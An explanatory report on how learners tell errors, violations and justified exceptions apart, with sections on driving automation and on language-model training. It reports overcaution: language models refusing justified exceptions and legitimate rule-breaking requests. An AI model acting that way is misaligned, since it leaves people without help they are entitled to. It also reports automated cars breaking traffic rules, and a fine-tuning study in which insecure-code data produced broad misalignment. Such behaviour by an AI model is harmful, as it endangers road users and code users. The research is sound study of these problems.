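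| Speed above the limit | Share of vehicles with cameras | Share afterwards | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 km/h | 18.4% | 35.7% | 1.9 times |
| 11–15 km/h | 1.4% | 5.2% | 3.7 times |
| 16 km/h or more | 0.6% | 2.9% | 4.8 times |

Drivers who never notice their speed should exceed the limit about as often with a camera as without one. The larger increases at higher speeds therefore suggest that speeding by a wide margin is more often deliberate, though drivers may also have expected that a small excess would not trigger the cameras.

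The reverse happened when Toronto first introduced cameras. SickKids' *Automated speed enforcement significantly reduces speeding in Toronto school zones* reports a study of 250 school zones in which the number of speeding vehicles fell by 45 percent, then returned to its earlier level once the cameras were gone. The cameras evidently changed drivers' behavior without permanently changing what they wanted. Global News reports that compliance at Ottawa's original camera sites rose from 16 to 87 percent over four years, and that speeding increased again after the province shut the cameras off.

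These figures describe thousands of drivers, so they cannot be used to classify a single act. With a long history of one driver, a developer could compare that driver's speed on similar roads with and without cameras. Someone who slows down only for cameras knows the limit and is choosing to exceed it elsewhere. But a driver caught on camera making way for an ambulance can be fined just like one in a hurry, so cameras may deter justified deviations as well as violations.

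### Protest, punishment and stated reasons

Other people's reactions are evidence about the norm. Bystanders who can see the ambulance will probably object to the hurried driver but not to the considerate one, so protest can help separate violations from justified deviations. Protest is less useful for separating errors from violations, because someone who honks at a car running a red light cannot tell whether its driver saw the light. Drivers also honk at people who are obeying the law, such as a driver waiting for a pedestrian.

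Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, point out that punishment gives people both a motive to comply with a norm and evidence that the norm exists. A lack of punishment is much weaker evidence that there is no norm, because enforcement is inconsistent. Toronto's speed limits stayed in force after its speed cameras were removed, but a program that inferred the limits from camera fines would have concluded that they had lapsed.

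Asking drivers for their reasons could in principle separate all three categories. "I didn't see the red light" suggests an error, "I was late" a violation, and "There was an ambulance behind me" a justified deviation. But people rationalise, and some lie. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 200 drivers who enter on red is making way for an ambulance, and that one in 20 of the others would falsely claim to be. A learner that accepted every such claim would approve about ten violations for each justified deviation. Rear-camera footage or the ambulance's location records would help to check these claims.

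### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

A program can also try to infer a rule from what people avoid. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume the program is given people's goals, such as reaching their destination quickly. If people repeatedly pass up a quicker option, the program infers a constraint, meaning that something is off limits.

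Let *C* be a set of possible constraints. If a course of action τ breaks none of them, its probability is

P(τ | *C*) = exp(*R*(τ)) / *Z*(*C*)

and otherwise its probability is zero. *R*(τ) is the total reward, and *Z*(*C*) is the sum of exp(*R*) over everything that *C* permits. Each added constraint removes some options from this sum, which makes the remaining options more probable. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how the program searches. It starts with no constraints, adds whichever one makes the demonstrations most probable, and repeats. It also needs a rule for when to stop, or it would prohibit everything that nobody happened to do.

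Suppose drivers who cared only about time would run a certain red light nine times out of ten, but ten drivers in a row stop. Without a constraint, the probability of this is one in ten billion. With the constraint "do not enter on red", it is 1, so the program adds the constraint.

Then an eleventh driver overlooks the light. The constraint gives this record a probability of zero, so the program has to reject the constraint, however many other drivers stopped. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the program can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. A developer would therefore have to remove the errors, violations and justified deviations first, which requires already knowing which records break the rule.

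*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to situations where an action can have several possible results, and estimates the demonstrator's risk tolerance at the same time. This might help with a driver who brakes for the light but slides over the line on ice, though it would not obviously help with a driver who never saw the light.

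### Inferring norms that people sometimes break

Bayesian inference can tolerate some violations. The program starts with a probability for each possible norm and updates it after every action:

P(norm | action) ∝ P(action | norm) × P(norm)

Suppose that 95 percent of drivers would stop at a light if there were a norm against running it, and only 10 percent would stop if there were not. Each driver who stops multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 9.5, and each who doesn't stop divides them by 18. If ten drivers stop and one doesn't, the odds still increase by a factor of more than 300 million, so the evidence for the norm remains strong despite one inattentive driver.

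However, the result depends on the assumed rate of violation. Of the 100 drivers at the stop sign in the earlier example, 62 did not stop. With the same assumptions, the program would infer that there was almost certainly no rule. To avoid this error, it would also have to allow for norms that most people break. It could then treat the 38 percent of drivers who stopped as evidence of a rule, because only 10 percent would have stopped without one.

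Oldenburg and Tan tested a method of this kind in a simulated world where agents gain reward by eating apples. A newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed up to five norms, such as one requiring agents in the role of cleaner to clean the river when it was more than 30 percent dirty. For each of 68 possible norms, the newcomer calculated how an agent that wanted apples but obeyed the norm would act, and used noisy rationality to turn this into probabilities for each action. It compared these with what the experienced agents did, and treated a norm as learned once the norm's probability reached 95 percent.

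After 300 steps with five norms in force, the newcomer had learned 83 percent of them, but only 32 percent of the norms it had learned were real. Some of the false ones came from coincidences. The river never became very dirty because others kept cleaning it, so the newcomer inferred that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55 percent dirty. It also learned overlapping versions of the same norm.

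One norm required farmers to pay the cleaner, but they had to run after the cleaner to do it, and payments often failed. After 300 steps, the program's average confidence in this norm was only 0.4. It often mistook a norm that was hard to follow for no norm at all. Oldenburg and Tan conclude that a better learner should distinguish an unintentional failure to comply from the absence of a norm. The experienced agents were all trying to comply, so the experiment did not test how the method handles deliberate violations.

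### Ranked rules

Some of a developer's rules will conflict. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method used on cars developed by the company nuTonomy. Each rule gives every possible outcome a number for how badly it breaks that rule. The developer ranks the rules by priority, but can leave some unranked relative to each other. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly.

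Here is how this might work for a car in front of an ambulance at a red light, with invented numbers. The highest-ranked rule comes first.

| What the car does | Other cars forced to brake | Delay to the ambulance | Distance over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays where it is | 0 | 40 s | 0 m |
| Edges aside over the line | 0 | 5 s | 2 m |
| Drives through the junction | 1 | 2 s | 25 m |

Driving through is the worst option because it endangers another car. Edging aside is better than staying put because helping the ambulance ranks above keeping behind the line. If the developer swaps those two rules, the car stays where it is, as British guidance requires. A ranking can therefore represent a justified deviation, and a developer can adapt it to local law.

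The ranking is strict, so saving the ambulance a tenth of a second would justify going ten metres over the line. To prevent this, a developer could count only delays of more than, say, ten seconds. Rulebooks also cover only outcomes, not motives, so a developer can use them to guide a car's actions but not to decide how far to trust a driver.

### Training a driving model on the Highway Code

In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) trained a model that takes in a camera image, the car's state and an instruction, and outputs throttle and steering. They first trained it to imitate about 20,000 recorded examples from a driving simulator, then trained it further on three rules based on the British Highway Code. The rules require drivers to suit their speed to the conditions, keep a safe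 distance from the vehicle ahead, and give way to pedestrians and cyclists in certain situations.

The Code leaves much of this to judgement, so the researchers had to choose their own numerical thresholds. In the second stage, the model proposed four actions for each image. A separate model described the scene, and a program predicted where each action would take the car and checked the rules. A rule scored 1 if the action satisfied it, −1 if the action broke it, and 0 if it did not apply. The reward for an action was

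average score of the applicable rules + 0.05 × share satisfied − (distance from the demonstrator's action)²

This table gives violation rates on new images for the best of three training methods, worked out from the average rule scores.

| Rule | After imitation | After training on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Give way to pedestrians and cyclists | 100% | 0% |
| Suit speed to the conditions | 4.0% | 0% |
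| Keep a safe following distance | 12.7% | 10.1% |

The violation rate for following distance fluctuated between 8 and 16 percent during training without clearly improving. Dagda and colleagues attribute this to the dependence of following distance on other vehicles, traffic lights and road conditions. In a separate set of runs, the final rate was 5.9 percent, still by far the highest of the three. Speed compliance improved mostly on icy roads, where it rose from 43.6 to 100 percent.

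When the researchers left the rule about giving way out of the reward, violations of it still fell to 6.1 percent. Most of the fall from 100 percent to zero must therefore have come from the other two rules or from further imitation. The first stage had evidently copied the demonstrator rather poorly, since the average error in copying the demonstrator's throttle fell from 47 to 19 percent in the second stage.

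The demonstrator was an automated program, so the data contained no human slips or deliberate violations. The researchers tested the model on recorded images, so its actions could not affect what happened next.

This kind of training leaves little room for justified deviations. The three rules are not ranked, and the reward has no term for whether there was a good reason to break one. A developer who foresees an exception could write it in, for example by specifying that a rule does not apply when an ambulance is waiting. The AI could learn an unforeseen deviation only if a demonstrator had made it and the penalty for departing from the demonstration outweighed the rule.

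The formula shows when that could happen. Suppose a demonstrator accelerates hard for a good reason where a rule calls for slowing down. Throttle runs from 0 to 1, so copying the demonstrator avoids a penalty of at most 1. If only that rule applies, obeying it instead of breaking it is worth 2.05, which always outweighs copying the demonstrator. If all three rules apply, obeying this one is worth only 0.68, and the model might learn the demonstrator's exception. Whether the model learned a justified deviation would thus depend on how many other rules applied, not on how good the reason was.

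### Language models as judges of exceptions

Language models can take into account reasons that a rule doesn't mention, so they might be able to judge unforeseen exceptions. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) compared models such as GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 303 people in the United States, using ten scenarios with six versions each. In one version, someone has fainted on the pavement beyond a red light, and 83.3 percent of people would drive through to help. In another, a friend has asked for flour costing no more than $10, and 92.3 percent would buy it for $10.01.

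The models were much stricter than people. OpenAI's models refused exceptions significantly more often than people did in all 60 versions, Claude models in 58, Llama models in 55 and Gemini models in 48. Asking GPT-4o to reason about consequences did not help much. It justified refusing to buy the flour by saying that the friend might be upset about the extra cent.

Training on people's answers worked better. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between how often the model and people refused.

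| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with reasons | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with reasons, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

People's reasons helped GPT-4o even though it received only 50 per scenario, compared with 303 plain answers. Gemini did slightly better with plain answers on the scenarios it was trained on. Both models also improved on unfamiliar scenarios, so they had learned something more general than a list of exceptions. But the study measures agreement with ordinary Americans, who may be too lenient or too strict.

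In experiments with legal cases, human judges sometimes depart from the law, and it is unclear whether these departures are errors. In *Judge AI* (2026), GPT decided an appeal against a conviction and usually agreed with human judges. They differed mainly when the defendant was sympathetic but precedent supported the conviction. GPT always upheld the conviction then, while the judges sometimes did not. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports that newer reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, followed the law in every case, more often than human judges.

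These models are better judges than people if every departure from the law is an error. But *Silicon Formalism* points out that judges may depart from the law to do justice, so the models may be failing to make justified exceptions. Mercy does not fully explain the judges' behaviour. According to *Judge AI*, they upheld a sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when precedent favoured reversing it than when precedent favoured upholding it. Mercy should have produced the opposite pattern, so some of the judges' departures may well have been errors.

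A model may also recognise a good exception and refuse to act on it. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, on 1,290 requests for help with breaking a rule. In most of the requests, the rule was plainly unjust, illegitimate or unfairly applied, or the user had a compelling reason to break it. The models declined 75.4 percent of these. They discussed whether the rule deserved obedience in 57.5 percent of them, but often declined anyway. Danger does not fully explain the refusals, because the models still declined 59.6 percent of the requests that required no knowledge that was dangerous in its own right.

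More permissive models were not much better at telling good exceptions from bad ones. Grok 4 helped with 58.0 percent of the justified requests, but also with 33.5 percent of the requests where the rule was fair and the user had no good reason to break it. Across all the models, the figures were 24.6 and 4.2 percent.

Some caution is reasonable, though, because every user's story was treated as true in the test. In ordinary use, a model usually has only the user's word, and a dishonest user can describe an unjust landlord or a medical emergency as easily as an honest user can. If models became much more likely to help anyone who gave a good reason, more people would have an incentive to invent one.

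## Consequences for automated driving

Automated cars sometimes break traffic rules on public roads. Some of them learned to drive partly from people and may have picked up the behavior that way, but a car may also speed because it misread a sign or because its maker wanted it to. Incident reports seldom establish the cause. The table sorts some known cases by what a car would have had to confuse if it had learned the behavior from people.

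| Possible confusion | What the car did | Has the maker, an investigator or a study blamed human driving data? |
|---|---|---|
| A common violation with normal driving | A Tesla rolled over a stop line | The maker, indirectly |
| An error with a choice | Teslas entered junctions on red | No |
| A justified deviation with a violation | Waymos blocked emergency crews | No |
| An unusual situation with an ordinary one | A Waymo tried to pass a police blockade | No |

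### Rolling through stop signs

The best evidence that a car would learn a violation from people is Tesla's experience with stop signs. In August 2023, Elon Musk demonstrated a new version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla system that does most of the driving under a person's supervision. InsideEVs reports that the car slowed at one stop sign but drove over the painted marker without stopping. Elluswamy said that in data Tesla had analysed, only 0.5 percent of people actually stopped at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

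If the training data had the same proportion, a network that imitated it would rarely or never stop. Musk's account implies that the network would have copied the violation if Tesla had not intervened. The 0.5 percent figure comes from a spoken remark, though, and it must depend heavily on how strictly Tesla defines a stop.

Regulators had already objected to this behaviour. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* (2023) mentions the 2022 recall of Tesla's software for running stop signs. The recalled software was older than the network Musk demonstrated, so the recall is not evidence of what that network learned from people.

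Tesla also tries to choose better demonstrations. Musk said during the drive that large amounts of mediocre data do not help. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, states that the network learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". It describes a programme called Golden Manual, in which trained operators drive to produce training data. They have covered about 2 million miles in Europe. These operators probably commit fewer violations than ordinary drivers.

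Stop signs remained a weak point in Tesla's own tests on fixed routes through six European cities. Safety drivers took over at 191 of 2,707 stop signs, or 7.1 percent, compared with 0.8 percent of intersections. Some of these takeovers may have been for late braking or hesitation rather than rolling stops. Tesla reports no safety-critical events in the tests.

### Speeding and overtaking in Belgium

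Speeding is harder to trace to a cause. Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, tested FSD over about 400 km during three days in July 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), the car exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones around Brussels. Landymore (2026) reports in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* that the car averaged 44 km/h in 55 percent of the zones. In 90 percent, it displayed the wrong limit, often 50 km/h, even though it had correctly identified a 30 km/h sign moments earlier.

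The group also tested the car on six cycle streets, where bicycles have priority, cars may not overtake them and the limit is 30 km/h. The car never displayed the right limit there. It repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists, and the supervising driver had to abort the manoeuvre several times.

The tests drew new attention on 10 November, when Woodard (2026) likened the results to human driving in *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*. The resemblance is real, but it doesn't show that the car learned the behaviour from people. A car that wrongly registered the limit as 50 km/h and drove at 44 was obeying the limit its software was using. A person who did the same would be making a mistake rather than committing a violation. Johanna.be drew a similar conclusion about cycle streets, which, in its view, the system neither recognises nor responds to properly.

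newmobility.news reports that Swedish investigators were surprised to find FSD routinely exceeding posted limits. Misread limits may not fully explain this, because Tesla also wants the car to exceed some limits it has detected. The company asked European regulators to let FSD drive at a speed that suits the surrounding traffic "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit". Deliberately exceeding detected limits would be Tesla's choice, whether the network learned it from drivers or engineers programmed it.

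A tester could partly separate these causes by comparing the car's speed in zones where it displayed a limit of 30 with its speed where it displayed 50. If it drove at 44 in both, the misread limit would not be the cause. Comparing its speed on busy and empty streets would show how much of the speeding came from following other cars.

The Belgian test was small, and a campaigning group ran it. But the group also reported results in Tesla's favour, including that the car was cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them. If the car learned both its courtesy and its speeding from people, Tesla would have to remove the speeding without losing the courtesy.

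### Red lights and copied errors

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into FSD in October 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2.9 million vehicles and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. The incidents injured 23 people and killed none. In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on red and collided with other vehicles. Another 18 complaints and one media report allege that the car failed to stop properly at a red light, failed to stay stopped, or displayed the wrong signal.

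These incidents resemble human errors, but NHTSA does not attribute them to human driving data. It is examining whether FSD detects traffic lights, displays them to the driver and responds to them correctly. Some details do not look like ordinary inattention. In at least some of the crashes, the car apparently stopped completely and then drove on while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Inattention would cause failures at many junctions, so repeated failures at one suggest that the software misreads something about it. A network could learn such a fault if many recorded drivers had misread the same junction, but nobody has shown that this happened in Joppa.

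An account from the University of Queensland (2026) of 100 days with FSD offers some evidence that the system's mistakes were not copied from people, since copied mistakes should look more familiar. The mistakes were surprising and sometimes dangerous because they were not the kind an experienced driver would make. For example, the car weaved from side to side almost every time at a small bridge that the writer had barely noticed before.

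In December 2025 NHTSA asked Tesla for more information. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) still describes the investigation as a preliminary evaluation.

### Exceptions that a car misses

The opposite failure is following a rule when a person would sensibly depart from it, or when the rule no longer applies. School zones are a mild example, because their lower speed limits apply only at certain times. The Queensland driver had to intervene more than 90 percent of the time at such limits. In the evening, the car obeyed a school-zone limit that was not in force, which broke no rule but missed the limit's built-in exception.

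Emergencies are more serious. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that as many as five Waymos in Austin, Texas, blocked police and emergency crews on their way to an active shooting. A California driver also said that two Waymos had boxed her in for nearly 50 minutes. A person blocking an ambulance might mount the kerb or cross a solid line to get out of the way.

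The Waymos in Austin may have stayed put because a rule forbade the way out, but they may instead have failed to recognise the emergency or been waiting for instructions. If Waymo's separate check against traffic laws lacked the right exception, it could also stop a car from making way even when the car had learned to do so. That would be mistaken compliance, as at the muster point on Piper Alpha.

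Selecting only law-abiding demonstrations could make this failure more common. Trained operators who are instructed to obey every rule will provide few examples of crossing a solid line to let an ambulance pass, and filtering out every recorded violation will remove such examples from ordinary drivers' data. Tesla or Waymo could stage these situations on a test track, but only the ones their engineers had thought of.

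Incident figures probably understate how often automated cars follow a rule when they should deviate from it. A car that waits too long behind a broken-down lorry mostly annoys the people behind it, so the error is less likely to be recorded than running a red light, which may appear in a crash report, a complaint or a camera's records.

### The Waymo at the police blockade

On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol ran a traffic break on Interstate 280 near San Francisco, slowing and holding traffic so that workers could clear debris. *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* (Potter) describes a driverless Waymo that edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitated, then settled back into the line after one of them swerved to close the gap. The Waymo was more aggressive in the account given in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral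 Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026), where it tried to speed past in the fast lane and then to steer round the officer who blocked it. It did not get through in either account.

Moving into an open lane to pass slower cars is normally lawful and sensible. It was wrong here only because the slower cars were police holding back the traffic. A driver who understood the blockade would have known that the road ahead was closed, even without a sign. Barmann wonders whether the car recognises police without flashing lights. If it doesn't, it would have treated the blockade as ordinary slow traffic. Neither Waymo nor the police have attributed the manoeuvre to the car's training on human driving.

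A similar cause may explain an incident in May. A passenger filmed a Waymo speeding through the cones of a construction zone on Highway 101 and past police officers. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later found that three Waymos had been involved. Waymo recalled its vehicles, stopped using freeways for two months and returned to them with software that included what it called "advanced scene recognition". The blockade suggests that the update did not cover every way a road can be closed.

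Teslas have also entered opposing lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn the wrong way, according to two crash reports, 18 complaints and two media reports listed by NHTSA. Tesla wants its network to learn human judgement, and one example Elluswamy has given is briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. A network could cause such incidents if it learned this manoeuvre without learning when it is safe, or if it misread the lane markings. NHTSA has not determined which happened.

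### Should a car match the traffic or obey the limit?

When most drivers speed, a developer has to choose whether its cars should match them or obey the limit. Tesla argues that a car travelling much more slowly than the vehicles around it creates a risk. Matching the speed of traffic can also compensate when the software misreads the limit.

To support this, Tesla analysed 708 randomly selected recordings from its European test cars. In each one, the car was exceeding the limit it had detected and at least one other vehicle was travelling the same way. Tesla excluded those made at low speeds, which left 680. In 668 of them, the car drove no faster than the median speed of the surrounding traffic. In the other 12, it was slightly faster than the median, but never faster than the fastest vehicle nearby.

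This shows that when FSD speeds in traffic, it usually drives no faster than the cars around it. But every recording was of a speeding car, so the analysis cannot show how often FSD speeds. It also leaves out empty roads. And if the surrounding cars were speeding too, as they often must have been, keeping pace with them is weak evidence that FSD was driving safely.

Older research partly supports the idea that unusual speeds are dangerous. In a 1964 study of rural highways in the United States, David Solomon found that slower and faster cars both had more crashes than cars near the average speed. But cars that are turning or pulling out are also slow, which may explain part of the higher risk for slow cars. In the 1990s, Kloeden and colleagues compared cars in injury crashes in Adelaide with other cars on the same streets, where the limit was 60 km/h. They found that the risk of such a crash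 roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above the limit, but was not significantly higher for slower cars.

The argument for matching traffic is weakest in the zones where Johanna.be tested. Suppose a car reacts to a child in the road within half a second and brakes hard on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared. From 30 km/h, it stops in about 9 metres. From 44 km/h, it would still be travelling at about 37 km/h after those 9 metres. A faster car behind might hit a car that kept to 30 km/h, but their vehicles would give both drivers protection that the child lacks.

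The law leaves little room for matching the speed of surrounding traffic either. Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30* explains that the general speed limit there is 30 km/h, with higher limits on certain major roads. Only trams, emergency vehicles on a mission and snow ploughs are exempt.

Tesla also points to its overall safety record. The table shows Tesla's 2025 figures for major collisions per million miles. The manually driven cars in the table are Teslas with active safety features.

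| Road | Manual, North America | FSD, North America | Manual, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.213 | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| Arterial | 0.459 | 0.144 | 0.252 |
| Urban collector | 0.760 | 0.383 | 0.454 |
| Local access | 0.999 | 0.597 | 0.619 |

In North America, FSD had far fewer major collisions than manual driving. Compared with manual driving in Europe, the advantage of FSD in North America is smaller, and there is no significant difference on highways and local roads. Because roads differ between the two continents, this comparison does not show how FSD would do in Europe. newmobility.news reports that regulators in Sweden, Germany and France share the concern that Tesla's safety data come from American roads.

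Tesla acknowledges that its fleet figures do not control for congestion, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the drive. People may well switch FSD on when driving is easy. A person also supervised each car and could prevent some collisions. EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026) reports that ten of eleven traffic-safety researchers consulted by Reuters called the company's published statistics misleading marketing.

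Even perfect crash figures would not settle the dispute about speed, because they measure the combined effect of everything FSD does. A system that never gets tired or distracted could crash less often than people while speeding, and less often still if it kept to the limit. To test this, Tesla could run the same software on similar roads with and without permission to exceed the limit, and compare near-collisions as well as crashes.

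Matching traffic is easiest to justify on a fast road where everyone slightly exceeds the limit and a slower car would force others to keep changing lanes. Even there, it is better for regulators to decide how much excess to allow than for a network to take its limit from nearby drivers. Otherwise automated cars could help to preserve speeding, because as their number grows they become part of the traffic that other cars match. Cars that keep to the limit would instead slow down some of the drivers behind them.

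A car can keep to lawful speeds and still drive like a human in other ways. It can learn from people how to merge or give way to a hesitant cyclist, while engineers set a firm maximum speed. The car would still need exceptions to that maximum and a reliable way of reading the speed limit.

### Who is responsible for a violation

In 2026 the answer depended mainly on whether a person was supervising. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April and considers that using it correctly contributes to road safety. RDW stresses that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. A spokesman for the Flemish transport ministry, which also approved FSD, told Reuters that the driver "remains 100% responsible" and must step in if the system fails to apply a traffic rule.

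This arrangement gives the driver a difficult task. In Belgium, the driver had to notice that the car was displaying the wrong speed limit, even though most people would probably trust the display. NHTSA also holds drivers responsible for obeying traffic laws, but it is investigating whether FSD gives them enough warning to prevent a violation. Some cars reportedly moved into opposing lanes with little notice.

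A driverless car has no driver to fine. According to DeGeurin, police and states are still working out how to punish the companies. A 2024 California law lets police, from July 2026, send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic rule. Potter found no report of a citation for the Waymo at the blockade, and the Highway Patrol said it had not been in contact with the company.

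Instead, the DMV suspended Waymo's driverless freeway operations in California from 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions". It cited the construction zone as well as the blockade, and judged that the earlier recall and restrictions had not solved the problem. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states, and Campbell (2026) confirms in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* that the pause covered the whole freeway service.

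Regulators can treat even a single violation by an automated car as evidence of a defect, because the same software drives every car in the fleet. If one car tries to pass a police blockade, the next one to meet a blockade may do the same. Suspending the whole fleet therefore makes some sense, although it would be absurd to suspend every human driver because one person tried to pass a blockade.

Regulators may soon have to make these distinctions for Tesla's driverless cars. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition alleging that the company's robotaxis speed past schools. The petition covers about 1,000 vehicles and four reported incidents, none of them a crash. NHTSA opened it on 9 October to decide whether to investigate.

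If the allegation is true, the remedy will depend on the cause. The cars need better perception or maps if they misread the signs. If they read the signs correctly but follow speeding traffic, they need a different instruction, and Tesla would be responsible for choosing the current one.

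## Language models trained on human text and judgments

Developers first train a language model on text that people wrote, then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that this network scores highly. Like an entry in a driving log, a rating records what a person did, but usually not why.

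### Ratings without reasons

Suppose a developer asks raters to mark an answer as harmful if it could help a criminal. One answer explains how to pick a lock, and three raters mark it harmless. The careless rater meant to choose "harmful" but clicked the wrong button. The dishonest rater marks everything harmless without reading it, because the job pays per answer. The dissenting rater concluded after some thought that the guideline should not cover a lawful hobby.

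The dataset contains the same label whether the rater made a slip, deliberately violated the instructions or had a considered objection to them. If the developer counts every label as a vote, the slip and the violation get as much weight as the objection. If the developer drops raters who often disagree with the majority, the objection is lost along with the slip and the violation.

One check is whether people agree with themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that the same person gave to very similar items in each of two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 percent of the PRISM pairs and 36 percent of the PluriHarms pairs. One person scored the same exchange, in which a user said "Hello" and the model offered to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.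 Another rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls at 100 for harm, but rated a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0.

The researchers examined 44 PRISM cases in which the items were identical. They attributed 25 to people who had no real opinion, 14 to people who formed one on the spot, four to confusion about the task and one to a genuine but unsettled view. But they inferred this largely from the content, reasoning that nobody has a stable opinion about a greeting. A rater with no opinion and a rater who isn't paying attention could produce the same scores. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that raters who pass attention checks are inconsistent too, which suggests that carelessness does not fully explain the inconsistency.

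Removing the least consistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. Those raters had given harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so removing them made the standard stricter as well as less noisy. The data don't show that the stricter standard is right. A consistency check would also miss a dishonest rater who marks everything harmless, because that rater is perfectly consistent.

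### Separating errors from disagreement

Asking raters to explain their labels, and later to judge those explanations, can help identify errors. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people label 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explain each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations made sense, without seeing who had written it. The researchers counted a label as an error if the people who had chosen it no longer accepted any of their own explanations for it.

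By this test, 129 of the 878 labels (15 percent) were errors. Without them, each pair of sentences still had 1.5 labels on average, so a good deal of the disagreement was legitimate.

In one pair, newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents according to the first sentence, and up to $5 according to the second. One annotator thought the first sentence implied the second, but all four annotators later rejected that explanation. Another called the pair a contradiction because the text said cents rather than dollars. That annotator later rejected this explanation too, although two of the other three accepted it. The test counts both labels as errors, but the contradiction label looks more like a defensible reading that the annotator gave up. The test also misses any mistake that the annotator still believes, and a dishonest annotator could get past it by endorsing the same label twice.

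Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested methods for finding the errors without asking the annotators about their own labels. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least likely to be wrong.

| How the method ranked the labels | Errors among the 100 most suspicious |
|---|---|
| At random | 15 |
| By how a small network learned each label during training | 24 |
| By how few of 100 crowdworkers had chosen the label | 35 |
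| By GPT-4's view of the explanations | 46 |
| By the other three annotators' view of the explanations | 47 |

Three trained colleagues who had read the reasons were better at finding labeling errors than a vote among 100 people, which is another reason not to treat the majority as correct. GPT-4 did almost as well as the colleagues, but nearly all the valid labels it wrongly flagged as errors were for sentences with more than one acceptable answer. A developer would want to keep those labels because they reflect reasoned disagreement.

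Two rounds of expert work are expensive. In *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025), language models write explanations for every possible label and then score them, and a label counts as an error if all its explanations score poorly. Removing these errors before training improved a model's predictions of the spread of labels among 100 crowdworkers more than removing the errors that people had found did. The method tests whether somebody could defend a label, but not whether the person who chose it had that defence in mind. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the VariErr data to estimate how difficult each item is and how the annotators consistently differ. These estimates could help identify errors, since an unusual label on an easy item is more likely to be one.

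None of these studies included raters known to be acting in bad faith, so they give little guidance on detecting violations.

### The same flawed code, with and without a request

The reason behind an act can also matter in the examples that a model imitates. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published an experiment in which the act stayed the same and only the apparent reason changed. They fine-tuned language models, that is, trained existing models further on a small set of examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the three datasets they used.

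| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment on standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary help with code | Code with security flaws, and no warning | Yes |
| Secure | Ordinary help with code | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same flawed code | No |

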